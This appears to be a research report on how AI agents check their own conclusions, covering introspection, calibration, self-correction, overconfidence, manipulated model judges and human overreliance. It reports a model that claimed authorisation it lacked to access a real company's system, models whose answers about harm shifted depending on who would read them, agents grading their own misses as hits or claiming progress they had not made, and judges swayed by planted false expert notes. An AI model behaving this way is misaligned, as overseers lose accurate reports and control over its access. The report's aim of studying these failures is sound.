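Lindsey tested for introspection by recording the pattern of internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model. He then added that pattern to the model's activity in a separate conversation. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked the model whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable settings. In these cases the model reported the injection before the concept had affected its words, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

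In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense. The model later said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It therefore seems to have used some trace of its earlier state to judge whether the word was its own, but that trace could mislead it. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and usually fail.

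Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such results show introspection. A model that reports an injected thought may only have noticed that something is unusual. To test this, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its internal activity alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed a version of Lindsey's original test, but both often reported this ordinary instruction as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it.

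Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words predicted the labels about as well as the models did, or better. In one case, a classifier given just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50% accuracy, compared with 46% for Llama 3-70B given the full examples. Success on this task therefore doesn't require access to internal states.

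Other evidence is mixed too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose predictions of its own behaviour suggested it had inside information about itself. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models that used a hint planted in the prompt acknowledged it in only a minority of their reasoning traces. If an agent writes "I have considered other causes", a reader should therefore look for those causes in the record before believing it.

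### What models said about their own bias

Anthropic questioned its models about their reasoning in the cybersecurity incidents. It told the internal research model that the model had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of the real internet, and asked whether this was biased. The model conceded the bias at least partly in every sampled answer and fully in 60%. In 28%, it also changed its conclusion to say that the internet was real.

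These answers are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear, because the question supplied the diagnosis and models often concede when a user objects. A control would be to make the same accusation after a run in which the model had weighed the evidence fairly. If it conceded just as often, the concession would have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it would provide no evidence that the model had weighed the evidence unfairly. Some answers suggest more than agreement. In one, the model admitted leaping to an explanation because it fitted its story, but denied explaining away the evidence from certificates.

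Claude Mythos 5 was less forthcoming, admitting bias only about 23% of the time when asked about it just after a harmful step in its own run. Its answers about possible harm also changed depending on who it thought would read them and whether Anthropic pressed it, so they can't all have accurately reported its confidence.

The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted bias 100% of the time, or close to it, when Anthropic placed them in the same recorded runs. However, other models had written the reasoning in those runs. Anthropic notes that the newer models might answer differently about their own reasoning, and a model that readily agrees with any accusation would also score close to 100%.

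Claude Opus 4.7's answers suggest that a more specific question can work better. When the model claimed to be authorised to access a real company's system, Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a live system. The model conceded every time that it did not. Although this question was also pointed, the model could check the answer against its instructions, which contained no such permission. An agent has nothing comparable to check when it is asked "Are you biased?"

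### The effect of seeing an earlier answer

When an agent checks its work, its earlier conclusion is usually in the context. In an experiment on city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues from Google DeepMind and University College London found that seeing its earlier answer can by itself raise a model's confidence. In half the trials, the prompt that gave the model advice also showed its first answer, and in the other half the prompt replaced that answer with "xx". The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each option, so they could measure it even when the model could not see its first answer.

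Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. In some trials the adviser's recommendation was blanked out, so the model received no new information. In these trials, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when its first answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. The model never changed its answer in that condition.

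Seeing its own answer gave the model no new evidence, because it had produced that answer from the same question and knowledge. It had in effect counted its own opinion twice. Simple copying doesn't explain the result. When the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one in an easy test about even numbers, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer.

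The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer about as often when the first answer was visible (33%) as when it was hidden (31%). In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, however, attributing a series of failed searches to a previous assistant didn't make agents more willing to try another route. An agent that reviews its conclusions as if someone else had written them may therefore stop favoring a stated answer but still be influenced by the work that led to it.

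People also tend to favour options they have chosen, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models for this bias in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. One agent chose between two job candidates, each with three positive, three negative and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second agent saw the decision and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o then scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits neutrally or favourably, and every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably.

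This is similar to the coding agent's problem: in both cases, an agent interprets an ambiguous observation in a way that suits an earlier decision. However, the first agent also saw the neutral traits, so it may have chosen a candidate partly because it had already interpreted those traits favourably. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment avoids this confound because it varies only whether the earlier answer is visible.

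Zhuang and colleagues also found that the bias grew when the prompt suggested that the model controlled the decision, and that just adding the words "to you" could have a large effect. In a separate memory test, larger models tended to show less bias. Some models were less biased than the 284 university-educated people who did the interpretation task, so an agent may be no worse than the person who would otherwise review its work. All the models tested are now old.

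### Finding an error without outside help

In intrinsic self-correction, a model criticises and revises its own answer without using tools, seeing the correct answer or getting feedback from people. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates this from correction with outside feedback, because a model that fixes its code after a failed test hasn't shown that it could have noticed the mistake by itself. In early experiments, models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside help, and sometimes made it worse.

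*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models can often repair an error once they know where it is, but have trouble finding it. The coding agent could probably rewrite its diagnosis easily if someone pointed to the note that called a permission error a network error. To find that note unaided, it has to doubt an entry that looks as reliable as the others.

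*The Self-Correction Illusion* also reports that whether a model explicitly flags an error depends on the role attached to the text containing it, which fits the effect of attribution in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. An earlier researcher called the difference between correcting one's own errors and correcting other people's a "blind spot", and suggested that it arises because training data contains few examples of writers correcting themselves. Adding the word "Wait" restored some of the missing corrections. This suggests that part of the problem is that models don't start looking for errors they could find.

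More capable models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that weaker models corrected theirs 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It proposes that stronger models avoid the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. That comparison included GPT-3.5, and most tests of self-correction use problems with definite answers, such as school arithmetic, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current agent would review a long debugging session.

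### Calibration and who does the grading

An agent that can't find its errors could still be useful if it knew how often it made them. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence should be true.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such probabilities. For each claim, one takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares:

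Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, while an agent that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the coding agent makes 100 claims of the form "this change will fix the test", each at 90% confidence, and 60 are right. Each correct claim contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. The agent's Brier score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time.

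But suppose the agent grades itself. It decides that 30 of the 40 failures were network errors and that its changes were right, so it records 90 hits and 10 misses:

| Who grades | Claims counted | Graded as right | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent grader | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.33 |
| Agent, counting 30 misses as hits | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Agent, leaving those 30 claims out | 70 | 60 | 86% | 0.12 |

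The agent is perfectly calibrated by its own grading, so it has no reason to lower its confidence. Leaving out the 30 claims as "invalid tests" hides almost as much of the error as counting them as successes, though it may look more cautious. In both cases, the category that kept the agent from revising its belief during the work also keeps it from doing so during the check. Keeping more records won't help unless someone else decides what counts as a miss, or the agent commits to a definition before it sees the results.

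An independent grader can still miss a problem by looking only at the overall figures. Suppose an agent makes another 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence, and 80 are right. Half concern its own code and half concern outside services:

| Category | Diagnoses | Right | Brier score at 80% confidence | Brier score at the category's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own code | 50 | 100% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Outside services | 50 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
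| Both | 100 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The agent is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 20 points overconfident about outside services and 20 points underconfident about its own code. A user who accepts any diagnosis made with at least 75% confidence would accept all 50 diagnoses about outside services, including the 20 wrong ones. If the agent had stated 60% confidence in those 50, the user would have checked them.

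Splitting the record by category works only if the agent assigned the category when it made the claim. If it can move failed diagnoses from "outside services" to "other" afterwards, it can inflate the apparent accuracy of its "outside services" diagnoses. Each category also needs enough cases to distinguish poor calibration from chance. An agent whose 80% claims are calibrated will get six or fewer out of ten right about 12% of the time, but will almost never get 30 or fewer right out of 50.

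A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its correct claims from its wrong ones. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which claims to check. Researchers measure the ability to tell them apart, called discrimination, by how often a randomly chosen correct claim received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 50%.

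### Overconfidence in working agents

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked coding agents to estimate their chances of success on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code change. The copy could read files but couldn't run tests.

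| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work | Discrimination after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Their estimates separated successes from failures slightly better beforehand than after they had seen the finished change, though with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent might not have the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible-looking change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

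The agents also lost confidence as they worked, but the drop was not a sign of failure. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly further on tasks the agent solved than on those it failed. An operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failing ones.

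Telling the copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence. On one task, a copy with the ordinary instructions estimated an 85% chance that a change adding a field to a list would succeed. A copy told to look for bugs noticed that later code would still omit the field, and estimated 25%. The change failed. But Kaddour and colleagues found that the instruction lowered GPT's estimates about as much for successes (11 points) as for failures (12 points). A simple formula that scaled down the original estimates would have produced better calibration than the search for bugs. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for failures, which suggests that the search found real problems, though again the evidence is weak.

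Every combination of judge and author was overconfident, so favouring one's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own.

These models are several generations old. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on household tasks in simulated rooms. After each action, the agent received an image and a written record of nearby objects. It then reported which parts of the task were complete, whether its last action had produced progress, no change or a setback, and what it expected to achieve by the end. The researchers made some actions fail without an error message, so the agent had to check the results.

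All eight models were generally overconfident. Late in the tasks, they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22 percentage points. They recognised real progress fairly well but often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. In one run, an agent that had to eat bread ate an aubergine instead, then reported progress with 96% confidence. In another, the bread had fallen to the floor, and the agent took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating, although its hunger level hadn't changed and the bread was still visible.

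These reports show that calibration can differ between categories. In every model, reports of "progress" were less accurate than reports of "no change", but the models didn't lower their confidence accordingly. Several models were underconfident when they reported no change. A single overall calibration figure would partly average out these opposite errors.

The misreadings also affected later beliefs. When an agent kept its forecast of the final result after a report of progress, its confidence rose even if the report was false, although by less than after a true one. When it changed its forecast after a false report, its estimate of how much it would complete rose by 30.6 points on average, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

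Self-monitoring worked in some respects. Forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the tasks went on, and all eight models judged more accurately after the task than before it. Kaddour and colleagues found no such gain from hindsight. One likely reason is that the household agents received new observations of the room, while the copies judging code could read it but not see it run. If so, a later check improves on an earlier one mainly when it draws on new evidence.

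Yang and colleagues also reduced calibration errors by adjusting the stated confidence with a formula fitted to other tasks, but this correction has limits. After adjustment, Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence in its reports of progress, no change or setback matched its accuracy almost exactly, with an error of 0.03%. Within a single task, however, its original confidence had separated right reports from wrong ones no better than chance. The formula couldn't add the missing information and gave nearly every report the same confidence.

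Agents doing research can show similar overconfidence. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent training a program that needed a score of 3,395 to match the baseline. The agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when the average score was about 17. It made such statements after changing code or launching a job, before it had measured anything. When intermediate results were poor, agents blamed settings or short training times and kept the same approach. These examples don't show how common the problem is.

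### Testing for predictable changes in confidence

Checking calibration requires knowing which claims were right. The martingale test doesn't, because it asks only whether an agent's current confidence predicts how that confidence will change. For an agent that follows Bayes' rule, it shouldn't, since the expected posterior equals the prior. He and colleagues measured departures from this rule by fitting a straight line to many pairs of starting and later opinions:

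change in confidence = a + M × starting confidence + random variation

They call the slope M the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1 and a is −0.05, a model that starts at 80% will move to 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% will move to 17%. Both become more confident in what they already thought, and anyone who knew their starting points could have predicted it.

In the researchers' tests of step-by-step reasoning, M was nearly always positive. It averaged only 0.037 on forecasting questions, compared with about 0.1 on contested opinions. For the acceptance of scientific papers, the reported average of 0.086 uses absolute values, and the average with signs included is 0.057. All three negative scores came from this subject, under instructions telling models to keep their first view. Those instructions should raise M, so M probably measures something besides stubbornness.

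The researchers also had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores from these debates clearly differed from zero. On questions about paper acceptance, all 18 were positive, and some were higher than with ordinary reasoning. Debate may therefore prevent the drift on some subjects but not on others.

On forecasting questions, setups with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, which an agent would get by always saying 50%, while setups with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25. This is a correlation across setups, and the researchers didn't find the same link for paper acceptance.

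Errors in measuring opinions probably don't explain the positive scores. If the judging model happens to rate a starting opinion too high, its next rating will tend to be lower, which makes M smaller. Such random errors would therefore hide some of the drift.

The test's main advantage for agents is that relabelling misses as hits can't improve the result. An operator could apply it to the confidence levels in an agent's logs without knowing the right answers. But the slope, M, can be zero even when an agent is biased towards one category. This happens if, for example, the agent becomes five points more confident in "simulated" after each batch of evidence, whatever its starting point. The bias then appears only in the intercept, a, or in the average change, which should also be zero.

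An agent that ignores all evidence passes both parts of the test, because its confidence never changes. If the coding agent writes "network problem, 60%" after every result, it gets zero, the best possible score. To detect this, an operator would need to include some results that should clearly change the agent's confidence, such as a status page that loads at once, and check whether the 60% changes.

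## Checks from outside the agent

An external check is any test, model or person outside an agent's own reasoning that judges the agent's claims. For example, an operator can plant a clear result in the agent's work and watch the agent's confidence. External checks are useful only to the extent that they can be right when the agent is wrong.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of an agent if the two don't share sources of error. They can share five things, shown here for a reviewer of the coding agent's network diagnosis:

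| What they share | How the agent's mistake gets past the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Context | The reviewer reads the agent's notes, which list four network errors and leave out the original messages |
| Categories | The reviewer sees the messages but has to file each one under "network" or "code", so an expired password has no heading |
| Selection of evidence | The reviewer sees complete messages, but only from the tests the agent chose to run |
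| Model | The reviewer is a copy of the same model and has the same trained habit of blaming timeouts on the network |
| Incentives | The reviewer, like the agent, gets credit for closing the case quickly |

Suppose true claims pass a check 90% of the time and false ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 and raises a probability of 50% to 82%. If a second check has the same pass rates and its errors are independent of the first's, two passes have a ratio of 4.5², or about 20, and raise the probability to 95%. But if both checks rely on the same misleading summary and therefore always reach the same verdict, two passes are as likely as one, so the ratio stays at 4.5 and the probability at 82%.

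Many pairs of checks fall between these extremes. Suppose the summary misleads every reader on 10% of false claims, and each reviewer independently passes one in nine of the rest, so each still passes 20% of false claims overall. Two passes then have a ratio of about 7.3. A third reviewer's pass leaves it at about 7.2, because 90% of the false claims that get past two reviewers are ones that mislead every reader. Three fully independent passes would have a ratio of 91.

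An operator can measure this overlap by planting false claims and counting how many pass both checks. With these error rates, 4% would pass both if the checks were independent, 11% if they overlapped as in the last example, and 20% if they shared all their errors.

Shared selection of evidence is harder to notice, because the reviewer may find nothing wrong with the work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing prior beliefs and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, partly because they tried several analyses and tended to report one that fitted the assigned belief. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes related work by Bertran and colleagues, in which an AI reviewer approved 86% of AI analysts' reports. Even among sound analyses, the conclusions depended on the analyst's model and persona.

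Suppose each defensible analysis supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If an agent chooses one analysis in advance and it supports the claim, the likelihood ratio is 4. If the agent instead runs five independent analyses and reports any that supports the claim, it will almost always find support for a true claim, but it will also find support for a false one 67% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.5. A reviewer could correctly confirm that the reported analysis contains no errors, but would need to know about the other four to notice the drop.

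### A false note to a judge with tools

Developers often use a language model to judge an agent's work, and may give this judge tools to inspect the results itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether judges with tools still defer to someone else's conclusion. Each judge received the full record of an agent's run and could query databases, run code or open files before deciding whether the agent had completed its task. The runs came from five datasets covering databases, file organisation, web research, command-line work and software repairs. Separate automatic checks provided the correct verdicts.

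Each judge assessed every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one sentence added to the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached a particular verdict on the run. That verdict was always the opposite of the judge's own, and no expert had reviewed any of the runs.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
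|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |

Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. This roughly matches the result for Opus, which abandoned 287 of its 747 correct verdicts (38%). Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and, by a small margin, the least accurate with it. On single datasets, the share of correct verdicts overturned ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on databases, although the Qwen figure is based on only 47 verdicts.

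Sonnet may look more resistant to pressure than it is, because it produced the runs it judged in two of the datasets (software repairs and command-line work), and the researchers suspect it favoured its own work there. On the other three datasets, it abandoned 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Opus. A judge that uses the same model as the agent can therefore seem to resist pressure when it is partly favouring its own work.

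Some deference would be reasonable, since the judges were wrong about a quarter of the time and a real expert's opinion is evidence. But in one database task, a judge without the note confirmed that the agent had correctly added all 200 customer records and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed the same facts, wrote that it would defer to the expert, and failed the run with 70% confidence. That change would require the expert's opinion to have a likelihood ratio of 231 in favour of failure. An expert who is right 95% of the time provides a ratio of only 19, which would have left the judge 84% confident of success.

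### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues compared each judge's records with and without the note and identified three failure modes:

- In over-trust, the judge checks the work, reaches the right conclusion and then defers, as it did with the customer records.
- In hallucination, the judge invents support for the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then claimed that the agent had worked on a backup copy and that the real files were elsewhere. A command it had just run showed that this was the right folder.
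- In under-investigation, the judge stops at the first sign that fits the note. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up its own tables with 12 rows. Without the note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables and scored the work at 25%. With a note calling the work complete, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and gave a score of 95%.

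Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's, while the two open models' failures were spread more evenly across all three modes. Three language models classified the failures by vote, with Opus 4.7 breaking ties, so Opus helped classify its own mistakes.

Over-trust can also change how the judge interprets the same evidence. An agent had to identify five East Asian string instruments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It called one a "huqin", while the museum's record calls it an "erhu", which is a type of huqin. The judge found this discrepancy both with and without the note. Without the note, it accepted the broader name and passed the run with 82% confidence, but with the note it treated the name as an error and failed the run with 92% confidence. The case was close, since one of the three assessments without the note also failed the run.

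Telling a judge to investigate more does little to reduce over-trust, because the judge already has the evidence it needs. Longer investigations correlated with more overturned verdicts for both Claude judges (0.21 and 0.23) and with fewer for the open models (−0.12 and −0.27), which more often stopped too early. In the customer-records case, the judge called the evidence clear and then ran more checks to reconcile it with the expert's opinion. Longer investigations may not cause the overturned verdicts, though. In that case, the conflict with the expert may have prompted the extra checks, and difficult cases could both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

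### Which notes had the most effect

To compare wordings, the researchers gave Sonnet failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible error types, along with notes in various forms that attributed all of these errors to each run. They then counted how many of the previously unmarked types Sonnet now marked as present.

| What varied | Wording | Share of unmarked error types that Sonnet added |
|---|---|---|
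| Purpose | States that the errors are present | 46–65% |
| Purpose | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| Source | Reviewer | 69% |
| Source | None named | 62% |
| Source | Automated checker | 54% |
| Source | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| Certainty | "Likely" | 41% |
| Certainty | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| Certainty | "Possibly" | 22% |

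Confident statements of fact from a supposed expert therefore had the most effect. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. So when the coding agent hands its work to a reviewer, writing "check whether the network is at fault" should bias the review less than writing "the network is at fault". A note in the judge's instructions or in a final message from the user had about twice the effect of one in the middle of the record.

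In the main pass-or-fail test, the researchers also tried a casual note from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

### Why the remedies also removed corrections

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, assuming that 75 of every 100 verdicts would be right without a note.

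| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Written guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| A second pass that overturns failing verdicts without specific evidence | 16% | 29% | 70 |

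The one-line warning helped most, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. The instruction to reach its own conclusion led the judge to use the note less, even when the note was right. Across the four judges, 33% of corrections came from the note prompting the judge to check something it had missed, and 38% came from reconsidering evidence the judge already had. In the other 29%, the judge simply deferred to a note that happened to be right, so losing those corrections involves no loss of good reasoning.

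The calculation favours the warning because the notes in this experiment contradicted every verdict, right or wrong. If a note came from a reviewer who was usually right, ignoring it would do more harm. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to counter, so it may work less well against other kinds of influence. The judges are no longer the newest models, and the study doesn't show how current ones would do.

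An agent's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning, as Mythos 5's references to a simulation did.

### People who check an AI's answers

A person doesn't share the agent's training, but reading its answer gives them part of its context. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first stated how confident they were, then saw an answer from GPT-4, now a very old model, and updated their confidence. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability.

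After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Their final accuracy was about 74%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer.

Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Finding no contradiction supports an answer only to the extent that research would have exposed a wrong one. If a non-expert finds no contradiction in 95% of searches about right answers and 80% of searches about wrong ones, finding none should raise their confidence from 75% to 78%, while finding one should lower it to 43%. Their average confidence in wrong answers would then fall to 71%. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which supports Recchia and colleagues' diagnosis of confirmation bias. However, the model gave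 only 12 wrong answers, and no group reconsidered its answers without doing research, so some of the increase may reflect growing trust in the model.

Half of the participants also received research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer, but these didn't improve their accuracy. When the model's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The participants did their own research, but the model had influenced which evidence they looked for.

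A person and a model can outperform either one alone without the person catching any of the model's errors. If someone knows 40% of the answers and accepts a model's answer for the rest, and the model gets 75% of those right, their joint score is 85%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy partly explains why, in an earlier study, people who could question a model did better on a factual quiz than people alone or the model alone. Their reanalysis found that conversations leading to right answers were shorter than those leading to wrong ones. The strategy does not protect against the model's errors on questions where the person knows too little to disagree.

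### Experts who adopt an agent's preferences

Experts can also lose their independence on questions that have no single right answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, report a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data, worked with an AI coding agent to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end it. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. These included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to include all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

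KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip secretly determined which option a participant's agent would favour for each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent opposed them than when it agreed.

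The coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because both options were defensible and the agent may have persuaded people with good arguments. But it is a problem for anyone who counts the expert's agreement as a second opinion. If two analysts each follow the same agent's preference 86% of the time, they agree on a given decision 76% of the time, and on all four decisions about 33% of the time. If each chose at random, they would agree on all four only 6% of the time. Readers could mistake the extra agreement for independent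 support, especially since most of the explanations don't mention the agent.

The agent also had benefits. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. Experience and expertise didn't reliably make participants less likely to follow the agent. But *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals in which experts more often examined an agent's output closely, and people who delegated more were more likely to submit invalid solutions. These findings are compatible, because expertise can help someone spot an invalid method without giving them a reason to reject a defensible one.

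*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people become less independent of a machine as they see more of its output, and recommends that they form a judgement before seeing its answer. It cites experiments in which this order reduced overreliance. It also suggests planting errors for reviewers to find, since people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

### Tests and recorded answers

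A test that runs as a program is much harder to influence with words. If it sends a real request to the payment service using the stored password, and the password has expired, the test will fail no matter what the agent has written in its notes. Similarly, a recorded answer that nobody can change after seeing the agent's work would prevent the agent from improving its calibration score by grading its own misses as hits.

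But the agent's categories can affect what the test covers. To make tests faster, programmers often replace an outside service with a simple stand-in. If the coding agent believes only the network can fail, it might write a stand-in that accepts any password, so the test would pass even with an expired password.

If a set of tests passes every correct change and catches 70% of faulty ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Running the same tests ten times doesn't increase the ratio, because the same 30% of faulty changes pass every time. A second set of tests may add little if its author works from the same incomplete specification.

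*Everything but the Software* (2026) describes an experiment with several safeguards against this problem. Agents built a case-management program by adding ten features in sequence. In one version of the experiment, they tidied the code after each feature, and the system undid any change that made a test fail. The agents could add tests but couldn't edit the protected examples. The researchers scored the finished program with 127 hidden tests, so the agents couldn't tailor their code to them. According to the paper, undoing changes after a failed test protects only the behaviour the tests cover. Hidden tests have the same limit, since somebody has to think of a requirement before it can be tested.

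Test results also protect a verdict only if they determine it. Brown and colleagues suggest that judges were harder to mislead about software repairs because that work is easier to verify. Their figures support this for Sonnet and Qwen, but Opus still abandoned 37% of its correct verdicts on repairs and GPT-OSS 36%. Repairs were also the only dataset in which false praise overturned more correct verdicts than false criticism did (36% versus 21%). The researchers think this may be because the agents' records already contained passing tests, which made a faulty repair easier to approve.

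Using the product is sometimes the quickest way to find a missing requirement. *Everything but the Software* began with a real project in which AI agents rebuilt a working program. The new version lacked staff settings that had worked in the old one, so the project's owner couldn't try it. The owner added more rules and checks, but the program needed the right configuration and a test of the whole system in use. The paper proposes that a person use a running version in every development cycle, though its experiment didn't test this.

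## Agent designs that keep evidence and belief apart

Most outside checks come after an agent has finished a task, when its notes may already have replaced the evidence. Developers can also design an agent so that its beliefs influence its evidence less while it works. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Measure | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State what each hypothesis predicts before a test | Reading every result as support | Working out the predictions, which may be wrong |
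| Spend some actions on tests that separate rival hypotheses | Never collecting contrary evidence | Actions that don't directly advance the task |
| Keep raw outputs beside their readings | Misreadings that nobody can correct later | Records that keep growing |
| Have a separate instance read outputs without knowing the favoured hypothesis | Misreading contrary evidence | Extra model calls and lost context |
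| Trace each stored claim to its source | Counting one observation several times | Record-keeping, and lost evidence if the agent discounts too much |

None of these is enough when an agent's actions make its belief true, as with the agent that set short time limits for jobs it expected to fail. Such an agent also has to record how it influenced the results.

### Predictions before results

Suppose the coding agent with the failing payment test gives a network fault a probability of 60%, an expired password 20% and a mistake in its own code 20%. Before running another test, it writes down how probable each result would be under each hypothesis (the figures are invented):

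| Test and result | Network fault | Expired password | Faulty code | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the payment test: it times out | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 bits |
| Open the public status page: it loads | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.51 bits |
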